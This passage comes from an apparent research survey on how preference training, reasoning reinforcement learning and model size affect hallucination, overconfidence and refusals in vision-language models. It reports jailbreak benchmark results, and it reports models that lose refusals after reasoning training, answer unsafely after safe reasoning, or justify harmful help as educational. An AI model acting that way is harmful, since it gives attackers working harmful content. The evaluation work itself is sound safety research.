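| Average rate of unsafe behavior | 46.6 → 38.9 | 65.4 → 47.1 | 40.2 → 13.9 |

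For the 7B model, the MMHal-Bench score rose by 0.86 while the hallucination rate stayed the same, a pattern also seen with LLaVA-RLHF. The improvements in hallucination, which Zhang and colleagues describe as notable, are much smaller than those of RLAIF-V, which trained specifically on factual errors.

Safety improved much more, but about 2,000 of the 30,000 prompts were about safety, many of them from VLGuard, and a few thousand such examples can greatly change a model's refusals. The gain therefore isn't evidence that general feedback improves safety. However, the 7B model's score for identifying risks in images fell from 82% to 76%. Within the LLaVA-OneVision family, the larger model gained more on most of the safety tests. This is only weak evidence that size affects the gains, because each size had one training run and the settings were chosen by search.

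### General preferences do not ensure trustworthiness

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained text-only models on preference data with no specific focus on truthfulness. They used about 100,000 comparisons from Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness to train Llama-7B and three sizes of the open Pythia family. They tested each model before training, after SFT on the preferred answers, and again after either PPO or DPO.

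On average, performance on an ethics test improved by 31%, while accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA fell by 25%. Agreement with stereotypes rose by 150%, privacy leaks rose by 12%, and toxicity hardly changed. SFT caused most of the decline in truthfulness and increase in bias, while the privacy leaks came mainly from PPO and DPO. Comparing only the first and last models would therefore have led researchers to attribute the harm from SFT to human feedback.

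Li and colleagues suggest that the models learned to agree with users. This would explain the rise in bias, because the bias test asks whether the model agrees with a stereotype and counts the yes answers. The same tendency might also explain some of the improvement in ethics. The ethics test asks whether an action is against human morality, and every action in it is wrong, so a model that says yes more often gets a better score.

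These were small base models from 2023, so their results may not carry over to a vision-language model whose backbone has already been carefully instruction-tuned. However, more recent evidence is consistent with them. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), reinforcement learning that did not explicitly reward trustworthiness increased stereotyping in text models and made their refusals inconsistent. The models declined harmless ethics questions but answered questions beyond their knowledge.

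## Reinforcement learning for reasoning: Qwen2.5-VL and the models trained from it

Since early 2025, many developers have trained vision-language models to write out their reasoning before they answer. A common method is RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program compares the final answer with a known solution. RLHF bases its reward on human preferences instead, but the optimization is much the same. In both methods, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Side effects of this optimization could therefore appear with either kind of reward, while side effects of human taste, such as a liking for long answers, should appear only when the reward comes from preferences.

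Many of these projects start from Qwen2.5-VL, which the Qwen Team released in January 2025. The resulting models are usually better at mathematics than the original, but several hallucinate more and refuse fewer harmful requests. Controlled experiments suggest that reinforcement learning is only part of the cause. The results depend heavily on whether the training tasks require using the image, and probably also on whether developers first fine-tuned the model on examples of reasoning.

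### A reward that checks only the final answer

The objective, as given in *HopChain* (2026), replaces the learned reward model of RLHF with a fixed rule:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(v,q,a)\sim D,\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[R(y,a)\right], \qquad R(y,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the final answer in } y \text{ matches } a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $a$ is the known solution, and $y$ includes the reasoning as well as the answer. The usual algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and each one gets a score relative to the group:

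$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{s + \epsilon}$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If two of five answers are correct, $\mu$ is 0.4 and $s$ is 0.49, so each correct answer gets +1.22 and each wrong one −0.82. Training then raises the probability of the correct answers and lowers that of the wrong ones. If all five are correct or all five are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing about correctness from that question. As in RLHF, a KL penalty usually discourages drift from the starting model.

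The rule does not check how the model reached its answer. If the model misreads a diagram, invents an angle and arrives at the right number by luck, training reinforces the whole response, including the invented angle.

### Reasoning models compared with their bases

*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu et al., 2025) compared eight reasoning models with the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-VL on five benchmarks of perception and hallucination, including MMHal-Bench. The reasoning models did worse at both sizes. The paper also compared training methods on four benchmarks. The original model did best, models trained with reinforcement learning alone came next, and models trained with SFT followed by reinforcement learning did worst.

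Liu and colleagues call their conclusions observational. Different teams built the models with different data, and Liu and colleagues took the details from published descriptions instead of retraining anything, so the ranking is not a controlled result. Their benchmark, RH-Bench, has 500 reasoning questions and 500 perception questions, and its results give an idea of how firm the ranking is. RH-AUC, in the last column, measures how well a model balances reasoning and perception.

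| Model | Training | Perception accuracy (%) | Reasoning accuracy (%) | RH-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMM-R1-3B | RL | 48.7 | 43.8 | 0.46 |
| Curr-ReFT-3B | SFT, then RL | 50.6 | 42.5 | 0.47 |
| Ocean-R1-3B | RL | 52.8 | 45.6 | 0.53 |
| R1-Onevision-7B | SFT, then RL | 55.7 | 44.2 | 0.46 |
| OpenVLThinker-7B | SFT, then RL | 59.2 | 48.9 | 0.54 |
| ThinkLite-VL-7B | RL | 63.3 | 50.4 | 0.52 |
| MM-Eureka-7B | RL | 62.0 | 54.0 | 0.55 |
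| MM-R1-7B | RL | 60.3 | 54.0 | 0.57 |
| Ocean-R1-7B | RL | 62.3 | 51.8 | 0.63 |

On perception, all four 7B models trained with reinforcement learning alone beat the two that had SFT first. At 3B, the model that had SFT first fell between the other two, so the evidence against SFT on this benchmark comes from two models. Liu and colleagues suggest that SFT teaches a model to imitate fixed patterns of reasoning, including unnecessary steps. The two 7B models with SFT did write longer answers to perception questions than the other four.

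The amount of training data explains little of the difference in perception scores. R1-Onevision was trained on the most examples, about 157,000, but had the lowest perception score of the 7B models. MM-R1 scored higher with 6,000. Ocean-R1 is the only recipe in the table used at both sizes, and its 7B version scored 9.5 points higher on perception than its smaller version. But the 7B version started from a stronger model, so this doesn't show that the side effects of reasoning training are smaller in larger models.

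### Attention and the length of reasoning

To explain this, Liu and colleagues examined attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input influences the next word. The reasoning model gave less attention to the image than the non-reasoning model did, especially in the deeper layers, and more to the user's instructions. When they made it reason for longer, its attention to the image fell further.

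Some of the second effect could occur because a model's attention always adds up to one, so a longer text leaves less for the image unless the model compensates. But attention to the instructions rose at the same time, which the longer text alone would not cause. Even so, less attention to the image does not necessarily mean that the model uses it less well.

Changing the length of the reasoning directly is a better test. Liu and colleagues did this in three ways: by capping the number of tokens, by adding the word "Wait" so that the model continued, and by shifting its internal vectors. For the third method, they averaged the vectors at each layer over long and over short pieces of reasoning, then added a multiple of the difference:

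$$d^\ell = S^\ell_{\text{long}} - S^\ell_{\text{short}}, \qquad S^\ell_{\text{new}} = S^\ell + \alpha\, d^\ell$$

A positive $\alpha$ lengthens the reasoning and a negative one shortens it. As the reasoning got longer, accuracy usually rose at first and then fell, and the best length was shorter for perception than for mathematics. Removing all the content of the reasoning lowered accuracy on both. The claim in the paper's title therefore holds only beyond a moderate length. The third method may also be confounded, because models tend to write more about hard questions, so the difference between the long and short averages may partly reflect difficulty.

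RH-AUC summarizes such an experiment in one number. Let $R_i$ be reasoning accuracy and $H_i$ perception accuracy at one length, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with the lengths sorted by $R_i$. The metric is the area under the resulting curve:

$$\text{RH-AUC} = \sum_{i=0}^{n-2} \frac{(R_{i+1} - R_i)(H_{i+1} + H_i)}{2}$$

Suppose rescaled reasoning accuracy is 0, 0.5 and 1 at three lengths. If rescaled perception accuracy is 1, 0.8 and 0 at those lengths, the area is 0.65. If it is 1, 0.2 and 0, the area is 0.35, because most of the fall in perception comes with the first half of the gain in reasoning. But if each model is rescaled separately, a fall in perception from 60% to 59% counts the same as a fall from 60% to 30%, so the metric is better read alongside the raw accuracies.

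### Training with the image removed

In *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled training experiment, which the comparison of finished models was not. They trained Qwen2.5-VL with GRPO on Geometry3K, a set of about 3,000 geometry problems with diagrams, then repeated the training with three damaged versions of the data. The first had blank diagrams, the second paired each problem with a random diagram from the dataset, and the third left the conditions and the question out of the text. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on four tests of visual mathematics with normal images.

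| Training | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen2.5-VL) | 39.7 | 50.9 |
| Normal data | 44.7 | 53.5 |
| Blank images | 42.3 | 53.2 |
| Random images | 42.5 | 54.2 |
| Text removed | 42.3 | 53.5 |

Training on damaged data produced about half of the normal gain at 3B and nearly all of it, or more, at 7B. Random images beat the correct ones by only 0.7 points, which may well be chance, but most of the 7B model's improvement clearly didn't come from learning to read diagrams.

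A model can learn from blank images because it sometimes gets the right answer anyway. Before training, the 7B model solved 9.7% of the Geometry3K problems without their diagrams. If all problems were equally hard, it would get at least one of five attempts right on about 40% of them, which is enough to give GRPO correct answers to reinforce. Zhang and colleagues point out that some of these correct answers contain sound reasoning about the text, and suggest that training mainly strengthens abilities the language model already has.

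They also conclude that larger models benefit more from training on such guesses. On Geometry3K problems with blank images, the 7B model improved by 4.4 points and the 3B model by 2.8. But on the four mathematics tests, blank-image training added 2.5 points at 3B and 2.3 at 7B. With two other training datasets, it added 7.1 and 2.5 points at 3B, and 3.9 and 1.5 at 7B. The larger model recovers a larger share of the normal gain mostly because its normal gain is smaller.

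Despite the paper's title, these tests measure accuracy in mathematics, not how often a model makes false statements about an image. They therefore neither confirm nor refute the finding that reasoning models hallucinate more. They do show that a common form of reasoning training gives the model little incentive to examine the image more carefully.

*Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with repeated runs. Training with gray canvases in place of the training images recovered 52% of the normal gain on Geometry3K for the 3B model and 78% for the 7B model (95% interval 64% to 92%). The gains almost vanished when the test images were removed too, so the trained models still needed images to answer well.

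Ye and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning alone can damage perception. They showed a model two coordinate plots that differ in one detail, asked the same question about a named point in each, and counted the pair as solved only if both answers were right. After 400 steps of training on real Geometry3K images, the 3B model's accuracy on the geometry problems rose from 17.5% to about 44%, but the share of plot pairs it solved fell from 45.5% to about 41% in each of two runs. This is the cleanest evidence that reasoning training can weaken a model's ability to read images. The drop is modest, though, and may depend on the training recipe. In a separate comparison, the 7B model gained 3.5 points on the same test after ordinary training with images.

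### Tasks and rewards that depend on the image

The same algorithm can improve perception if the model has to read the image correctly to earn the reward. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on plots with questions that can't be answered from the text alone, such as the $x$-coordinate of the lowest point. On plots more crowded than any in training, accuracy rose from 42.5% to 87.5% in 100 steps. Training on gray canvases gave essentially no gain this time. When they kept the images but added a caption containing the answer, the gain after 30 steps was 12 points instead of 32, although the model earned nearly the full reward with or without the caption. The vision encoder stayed frozen in these runs, so the language model learned to use the same image vectors better.

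These plots are artificial, and Ye and colleagues leave natural images to later work. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) used photographs. They wrote 2,728 questions about what photographs do and don't show, and trained three models on part of the set with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The table shows results on two outside tests. HallusionBench consists of questions designed to provoke visual mistakes. The last column is the percentage of descriptions that name an object not in the picture.

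| Model | HallusionBench accuracy, before → after (%) | Descriptions with a hallucinated object, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.2 → 67.7 | 36.8 → 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.5 → 69.8 | 33.4 → 30.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.0 → 69.3 | 29.6 → 28.8 |

Five of the six results improved, so reinforcement learning does not always increase hallucination in these models. The improvements are small, and an improvement in the last column could mean that the descriptions are more accurate or only that they mention less.

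Pang and colleagues also tested whether people could spot the errors that remained. Ten participants judged 100 false sentences from each version of LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B without knowing which version each came from. They caught 70% of the original model's errors and 60% of those left after DAPO, possibly because training removes the obvious mistakes first. The size of the drop is uncertain because the test covered one model and 100 sentences per version.

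To counter this, Pang and colleagues made subtle mistakes more expensive:

$$R = C - k\,w\,(1 - C)$$

Here $C$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $w$ is the share of people who judged the item wrongly, and $k$ is a weight adjusted during training. If four in five people judged an item wrongly, a wrong answer from the model lowers the reward by $0.8k$. With this reward, participants caught 77% of the remaining errors, and the model answered slightly more questions correctly than after ordinary DAPO.

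The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning training makes models better at admitting ignorance. *VirtueBench* (2026) tests whether models decline to answer when a video doesn't contain the answer, and GPT-5 did so more reliably than its non-reasoning counterpart, GPT-5-chat. OpenAI has not disclosed everything that differs between the two, so reasoning training may not be the cause. For text, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies in which reasoning models were worse at recognizing unanswerable questions. Verifiable rewards of this kind, like LLaVA-RLHF's correctness bonus, penalize a wrong guess no more than an admission of ignorance.

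### Refusals after reasoning training

*SafeMLRM* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared five reasoning models with the four models they came from. The average attack success rate rose from 28.2% in the original models to 59.5% in the reasoning models, an increase of 31 points, though the abstract gives 37. These figures count harmful reasoning as well as harmful answers; for answers alone, the increase was 26 points.

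The effect was much larger for plain requests than for jailbreaks. GPT-4o-mini rated each response from 0 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful). Averaged over ten kinds of request from MM-SafetyBench, the ratings for Qwen2.5-VL and two models trained from it were:

| Model | Training | Plain text requests | Jailbreaks with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | – | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| MM-Eureka-Qwen | RL | 3.2 | 3.9 |
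| R1-Onevision | SFT, then RL | 3.6 | 4.2 |

Qwen2.5-VL already complied with most of the jailbreaks, so its safety against them could not fall much further. Its refusals had worked mainly on plain requests, and both reasoning models lost much of that protection. Some of the difference may come from the prompt instead of the training, because Fang and colleagues gave the reasoning models a template that separates thinking from answering and did not use it for the original models.

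*Think in Safety* (Lou, Li and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison using only harder tests. After reasoning training, attack success rates on three jailbreak benchmarks rose by 11.5 points on average, but the increase varied greatly. The table shows the rates, in percent, for four models before and after this training.

| Original model → reasoning model | Training | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench | JailBreakV |
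|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B → MM-Eureka | RL | 71.4 → 72.2 | 59.6 → 60.1 | 15.0 → 11.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B → LMM-R1 | RL | 66.3 → 69.8 | 66.2 → 68.2 | 12.1 → 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B → R1-Onevision | SFT, then RL | 67.2 → 72.2 | 66.5 → 79.6 | 12.5 → 32.1 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B → LLaVA-CoT | SFT | 55.8 → 84.8 | 38.5 → 72.3 | 5.7 → 33.6 |

The two models trained with reinforcement learning alone changed little, and the one trained only with SFT changed most. This fits the earlier evidence that SFT on examples without refusals weakens refusals, and research cited by Zhang and colleagues in which reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than SFT. But the four models come from four teams, and Llama-3.2-Vision was safer than the others to begin with. The MM-Eureka result doesn't contradict Fang and colleagues, who tested a different version, built on Qwen2.5-VL. That version also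 changed little under jailbreaks. Its large drop in safety was on plain requests, which Lou and colleagues did not test.

Reasoning can also help a model detect danger, but not consistently. On SIUO, which pairs questions and pictures that are harmless separately but dangerous together, Kimi-VL's safety score rose from 25.0 to 35.9 after reasoning training, while R1-Onevision's fell from 29.9 to 17.3. Models can also give unsafe answers after safe reasoning, as R1-Onevision did in 29.4% of cases on FigStep. In other cases, models recognized the harmful intent but then justified helping, for instance by treating the request as educational.

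The lost refusals seem to be recoverable. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) reports that on Hades, another jailbreak benchmark, attacks succeeded 69.1% of the time against R1-Onevision, compared with 19.1% against Qwen2.5-VL. Steering only the first one to three reasoning steps toward safety sharply reduced successful attacks without retraining. Developers can also include safety in the reinforcement learning reward. *SaFeR-VLM* (2025) does this and reports better safety than larger open models, with competitive helpfulness. As with LLaVA-1.5, developers can also train on safety examples written as reasoning, which improved the models that Lou and colleagues retrained.

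Newer models have kept more of their refusals. However, in tests by Li, Zhang and colleagues, the thinking version of Qwen3.5-9B refused neutral questions about harmful images far less often than the ordinary version.

### Confident errors at each stage of training

Few vision-language models have public checkpoints from every stage of training, but some text-only models do. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four successive versions of Llama-3.1-8B from the open Tülu 3 project on 22,267 factual questions. It counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95.

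| Stage | Confident wrong answers | Confident correct answers (% of questions) | Share of confident answers that were wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 63 | 6.5 | 4 |
| After SFT | 258 | 13.3 | 8 |
| After DPO | 621 | 21.3 | 12 |
| After RL with verifiable rewards | 852 | 24.6 | 13 |

Huang and colleagues emphasize that the number of confident errors grew more than thirteenfold. But the model also became confident about many more correct answers, so the share of confident answers that were wrong roughly tripled. Almost all of that increase came from SFT and DPO. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards added 231 confident errors, compared with 363 from DPO, and hardly changed the share.

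In their results for a Mistral-based model, confident errors rose more sharply, from 13 after SFT to 655 after DPO. But the SFT version answered in full sentences, and a sentence with several ordinary word choices rarely reaches an average probability of 0.95. The Tülu versions are much easier to compare because they all gave answers of about three tokens.

DPO could plausibly cause overconfidence because its loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected answers widens, so training can continue to sharpen the model's probabilities after it has learned which answer is better. When Huang and colleagues limited the growth of that gap in Mistral-7B, confident errors fell by up to 35% compared with ordinary DPO. They did not test models with images. Kim, Choi and colleagues found that image training also makes a backbone overconfident, so a vision-language model that goes through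 preference training may become overconfident for both reasons.

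## Small and large versions of current open models: accuracy and refusals

Developers now release most open vision-language models in several sizes. The larger versions usually answer more questions correctly and refuse more harmful requests, but there are many exceptions. On some types of question, a smaller model beats a larger one from the same family by more than 20 points. A small model can also seem safe only because it fails at the harmful tasks it attempts. Developers train each size somewhat differently, so the gap between two sizes cannot be attributed to parameter count alone.

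### Questions that only the smaller model gets right

In October 2026, Saxena and colleagues compared 19 models: six sizes of Qwen3-VL, eight of InternVL3.5, three of Google's Gemma 3 and two of Molmo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI. Each model answered the same 29,386 questions from eight benchmarks, with its thinking mode turned off. The benchmarks sort their questions into categories, so two models from one family can be compared category by category. For each pair, Saxena and colleagues counted the questions on which the two models disagreed:

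$$\text{Net} = N(\text{only the smaller model is right}) - N(\text{only the larger model is right})$$

Dividing the net count by the number of questions gives the smaller model's lead in accuracy.

The largest net count is on Jigsaw, where the model must choose the piece that completes a photograph. Qwen3-VL-4B scored 84% on this task, and the mixture-of-experts version, 30B-A3B, scored 60%. Only the 4B model was right on 45 of the 150 questions, and only the 30B model was right on 9, which gives a net count of 36, or 24% of the questions. If the two models were equally good, each of these 54 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and a split this favourable to the smaller model would occur less than once in a million tries.

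Saxena and colleagues report a reversal when the smaller model leads by a net five or more questions in a category with at least 20 shared questions. That happened in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. The larger model was ahead in 74.8% of all comparisons, and by at least five questions in 5,000. When they compared only the smallest and largest Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 models, the smaller one won by five or more in just 9 of 666 comparisons. A larger model therefore almost always does better when the difference in size is big enough, but not always when it is modest.

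Many of the 375 reversals could be due to chance. Tested individually, 133 are statistically significant at the 5% level. But with 10,434 comparisons, some would reach that level by chance, and after a correction for this only 16 remain significant. The same correction leaves 2,478 significant results in favour of the larger model. Saxena and colleagues repeated six of the strongest reversals on different hardware, with the same prompts and no random sampling. All six appeared again, but the net counts changed by as much as 11. More than two thirds of the 375 reversals have a net count of 10 or less, which is smaller than the largest of those changes.

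Without the mixture-of-experts models, 193 reversals remain, about 3.5% of the comparisons between dense models (those that use all their parameters for every token). That rate is nearly the same as before. However, the rate was 6.1% among pairs in which the nominally larger model had less than twice the active parameters of the smaller one, so some reversals come from ranking models by total size.

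### What a reversal says about the smaller model

Five of the ten strongest reversals come from two categories in which the smaller model was probably guessing. In one, the model must pick the real photograph from four images. In the repeated tests, InternVL3.5-2B got 23.5% right, about chance level, and the 30B-A3B version got 2.3%. In the other, the model sees two frames of a video and must say whether the camera moved left or right. Qwen3-VL-2B and 8B each got 51.9% right, while the 32B model got 24.1%.

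The 32B model's 24% on a two-way choice is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it must detect something about the camera's movement and then draw the wrong conclusion. In one published example, it notes where a thermos appears in each frame but infers the opposite of the camera's true direction. A user would still be worse off with the 32B model's answers, but the 2B model has no real skill at the task either. The 84% on Jigsaw, by contrast, is far above chance.

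Larger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones on questions with practical consequences. On 100 questions about driving scenes, the largest Qwen3-VL, with 235 billion parameters, scored 14 to 23 points below every smaller version. In one example, it called a red traffic light yellow, while the 2B version answered correctly.

Asking the models to reason step by step removed many of the 375 reversals. Ninety-six persisted with a net count of at least five, and 101 turned into a lead of at least five for the larger model. Part of the change came from the smaller models, which became less accurate in 251 cases. Reasoning helped least in the categories that depend on perception. On BLINK, the benchmark that includes Jigsaw, 42% of the reversals persisted, compared with 8% on the test questions of MMMU, a university-level exam. This is consistent with the evidence from reasoning training,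 where practice at mathematics did little to make models examine the image more carefully.

These benchmarks test accuracy, mostly with multiple-choice or yes/no questions, and don't measure how often a model invents something in a description. MMT-Bench does have an 80-question category labelled "hallucination". In that category, a smaller model beat a larger one from the same family only once across the four families, when InternVL3.5-4B beat the 8B version by a net five questions. In the visual illusions category, this happened eleven times.

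### Hallucination scores by size

The developers' own reports give more direct evidence. HallusionBench asks yes/no questions designed to expose when a model relies on expectations instead of the image or misreads the image. *HallusionBench* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, noted that models such as LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated less as their backbones grew. The table gives later scores from *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* and *InternVL3.5* (2025), with the number of active parameters in brackets for mixture-of-experts models.

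| Parameters | Qwen3-VL, HallusionBench | InternVL3.5, HallusionBench | InternVL3.5, POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | – | 41.0 | 86.8 |
| 2B | 51.4 | 48.6 | 87.2 |
| 4B | 57.6 | 44.8 | 88.9 |
| 8B | 61.1 | 54.5 | 88.7 |
| 14B | – | 54.0 | 87.7 |
| 20B (4B) | – | 52.0 | 89.4 |
| 30B (3B) | 61.5 | 53.8 | 89.6 |
| 32B or 38B | 63.8 | 59.7 | 90.4 |
| 235B (22B) or 241B (28B) | 63.2 | 57.3 | 90.7 |

Scores in both families improve with size, but unevenly. Qwen3-VL gains 9.7 points on HallusionBench from 2B to 8B and only 2.7 more from 8B to 32B. The largest model in each family scores slightly below the largest dense one. InternVL3.5 also drops by almost four points from 2B to 4B, and its biggest gain among the larger models, from 14B to 38B, coincides with a switch from a 0.3-billion-parameter vision encoder to a 5.5-billion-parameter one.

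Gemma 3 avoids that problem because all three sizes share one frozen encoder. *InternVL3.5* reports that Gemma 3 12B and 27B score 47.2 and 47.9 on HallusionBench, and 85.2 and 85.8 on POPE, so more than doubling the model's size made very little difference to either score. Even with the same encoder, though, the larger model can be less accurate. Saxena and colleagues found that the 12B version got 95% of 41 school science questions about particle motion right, while the 27B version got 51% right.

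The measured effect of model size also depends on the benchmark. In the previous generation, described in *InternVL3* (2025), HallusionBench scores rose from 41.4 at 1B to 59.1 at 78B, while POPE scores were 90.7 and 90.3. POPE's simple questions and label errors can hide improvements. HallusionBench can overstate improvements in perception because it also tests reasoning, which larger models are generally better at.

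Training can change these scores as much as size does. The 1B model's POPE score fell by 3.9 points from InternVL3 to InternVL3.5, which equals the difference between the 1B and 241B versions of InternVL3.5. The developers say that optimizing for text and reasoning slightly weakened the newer models' general image understanding. In Qwen3-VL, however, the "thinking" versions score 3.5 to 6.5 points higher on HallusionBench than the ordinary versions of the same size. The 4B thinking model, at 64.1, matches the ordinary 32B model. So reasoning training does not always make models hallucinate more, at least on questions where reasoning helps.

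Increasing model size does not seem to reduce some kinds of hallucination. *PVFH-Bench* (2026) includes questions with a false premise about what is where in an image. Qwen3-VL-8B and 32B both scored 58.14% on these questions (150 of 258). Their POPE accuracies were nearly equal, at 88.8% and 89.1%.

Larger models may also give poorly supported explanations. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, used Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 32B as safety guards, models that classify content as harmful or harmless and explain why. They split each explanation into individual visual claims and checked these against the image. When the models reasoned without extra tools or procedures, the share of supported claims was slightly lower for the 32B model on all four datasets. On one set of memes, for example, it was 69.1%, compared with 73.3% for the 7B model. But when the visual claims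 were correct, the 32B model scored 7 to 14 points higher on explaining what made the content harmful or harmless.

### Larger models refuse more harmful requests about memes

*Are Vision-Language Models Safe in the Wild?* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2025) tested refusals with real internet memes. GPT-4o wrote instructions related to each meme, such as a request for fake news or a scam email. The benchmark contains 46,599 harmful requests and 3,831 harmless ones. WildGuard judged whether each answer was a refusal and whether it was harmful. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the answer accomplished the task, and it agreed with a human annotator on 93% of a sample.

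The table shows results for harmful requests with the meme attached, in percent. The last column is calculated from the refusal and completion rates, assuming that a refused request never counts as completed.

| Model | Refused | Harmful answer | Task completed | Completed when not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-1B | 42.9 | 45.1 | 14.4 | 25 |
| InternVL2.5-2B | 58.7 | 30.2 | 15.8 | 38 |
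| InternVL2.5-4B | 52.1 | 34.1 | 28.9 | 60 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 58.3 | 30.1 | 28.3 | 68 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 68.2 | 20.4 | 21.4 | 67 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 68.4 | 16.3 | 22.1 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 17.5 | 70.5 | 17.2 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 39.1 | 50.9 | 29.5 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 79.5 | 8.8 | 18.0 | 88 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 9.6 | 75.4 | 45.9 | 51 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 12.3 | 69.1 | 45.8 | 52 |

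In the InternVL2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL families, the largest models refused harmful requests far more often than the smallest and gave far fewer harmful answers. Lee, Jang and colleagues call the trend in InternVL2.5 consistent, though the 4B version was less safe than the 2B version on both measures. Every model in the table refused at most 3% of the harmless requests, and the two largest refused almost none, so the extra refusals did not come from general caution. But these requests were plainly harmless, which makes them an easier test of over-refusal than XSTest.

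The gap between sizes narrowed when the models first had to describe the meme and received the harmful request in the next turn. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's rate of harmful answers fell from 70.5% in a single turn to 43.7%, while the 32B model's rate stayed just below 9%. The small model could evidently recognize more of the harmful requests than it had refused in a single turn.

### Ability and willingness

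A model completes a harmful task only if it is willing to try and able to succeed:

$$P(\text{completed}) = P(\text{not refused}) \times P(\text{completed} \mid \text{not refused})$$

For InternVL2.5-1B, this is 0.57 × 0.25, or about 14%, and for the 38B version it is 0.32 × 0.70, or about 22%. The larger model attempted far fewer of the harmful tasks but completed more of them because it was much more capable. Judged by completed tasks alone, the 1B model would look like the safest in its family, although it gave harmful answers nearly three times as often as the 38B model.

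The small models completed fewer harmless tasks than the large ones, which confirms that they lack ability. InternVL2.5-1B completed 51% of these tasks and the 38B version 84%. Qwen2.5-VL completed 31% at 3B and 92% at 32B. In both families, completion of harmful tasks peaked between 4B and 8B, so mid-sized models can be the most useful to an attacker. Lee, Jang and colleagues attribute the low rates at 1B and 2B to a limited ability to follow instructions, and the decline at 26B and 38B to more frequent refusals.

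This calculation is only a rough guide because the models refused different requests. A large model probably refuses the most harmful requests and attempts the milder ones, which may also be easier. Qwen2.5-VL-32B completed 18.0% of the supposedly harmful tasks but gave harmful answers to only 8.8%, so WildGuard classified its answers to at least half of the completed tasks as harmless. In some of these cases the judges may have given conflicting results, and in others the model may have completed the task harmlessly.

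Which measure matters depends on the type of harm. Insults and sexual content can do harm even when the answer fails at the task, so the 1B model's high rate of harmful answers counts against it. Instructions for making malware are much less dangerous if they don't work. If a developer improves a small model's abilities but leaves its refusals unchanged, the risk from instructions like these will probably grow.

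### Newer and larger Qwen models in ten languages

*Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested three generations of Qwen models with 100,440 harmful image-text pairs in ten languages. In about half of the pairs, the text contains the harmful request and the picture is relevant but harmless. In the rest, the harm is mainly in the picture. GPT-5 judged the models' answers and agreed with human judges 93% of the time on average.

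Newer Qwen models were safer, and so were larger ones. The average attack success rate for models of 8B or less fell from 53.8% for Qwen2-VL to 46.5% for Qwen2.5-VL and 31.3% for Qwen3-VL. Because the averages cover models of similar size, the improvement must come mostly from changes in how Qwen built and trained them. Within Qwen2.5-VL, the rate fell from 54.8% for the 3B model to 38.2% for the 7B model. Differences between developers can be as large, with rates of about 23% for Llama-3.2-Vision-11B and about 40% for InternVL3.5-8B.

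The improvement varied by language. The next table shows attack success rates in percent, separating English and Chinese, which have the most training data, from the other eight languages.

| Qwen generation | Harm in the text: English and Chinese | Harm in the text: other languages | Harm in the image: English and Chinese | Harm in the image: other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 67.8 | 70.3 | 43.6 | 35.9 |
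| Qwen2.5-VL | 49.7 | 56.6 | 37.8 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 23.8 | 35.7 | 26.4 | 29.8 |

When the harm was in the text, responses became much safer in every language group, but English and Chinese improved more. The gap between the groups widened from 2.5 points to 11.9. With Qwen-Guard as a second judge, it widened by nearly the same amount, from 3.8 to 12.7. An obvious explanation is that safety training uses mostly English and Chinese examples, though Shi and colleagues did not examine the training data.

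On harmful images, by contrast, Qwen2-VL was less safe in English and Chinese than in the other languages. Shi and colleagues suggest that it understood harmful images better in the languages it knew best. In one example, a model explains a type of malware named in an English image, but misreads the Arabic version and gives a harmless answer about something else. From Qwen2-VL to Qwen3-VL, attack success in the other languages fell by only six points. A better understanding of the images may have partly offset better refusals. Weaker language ability could also explain Norwegian's low attack success rate, since Shi and colleagues suspect that the models follow instructions less well in Norwegian.

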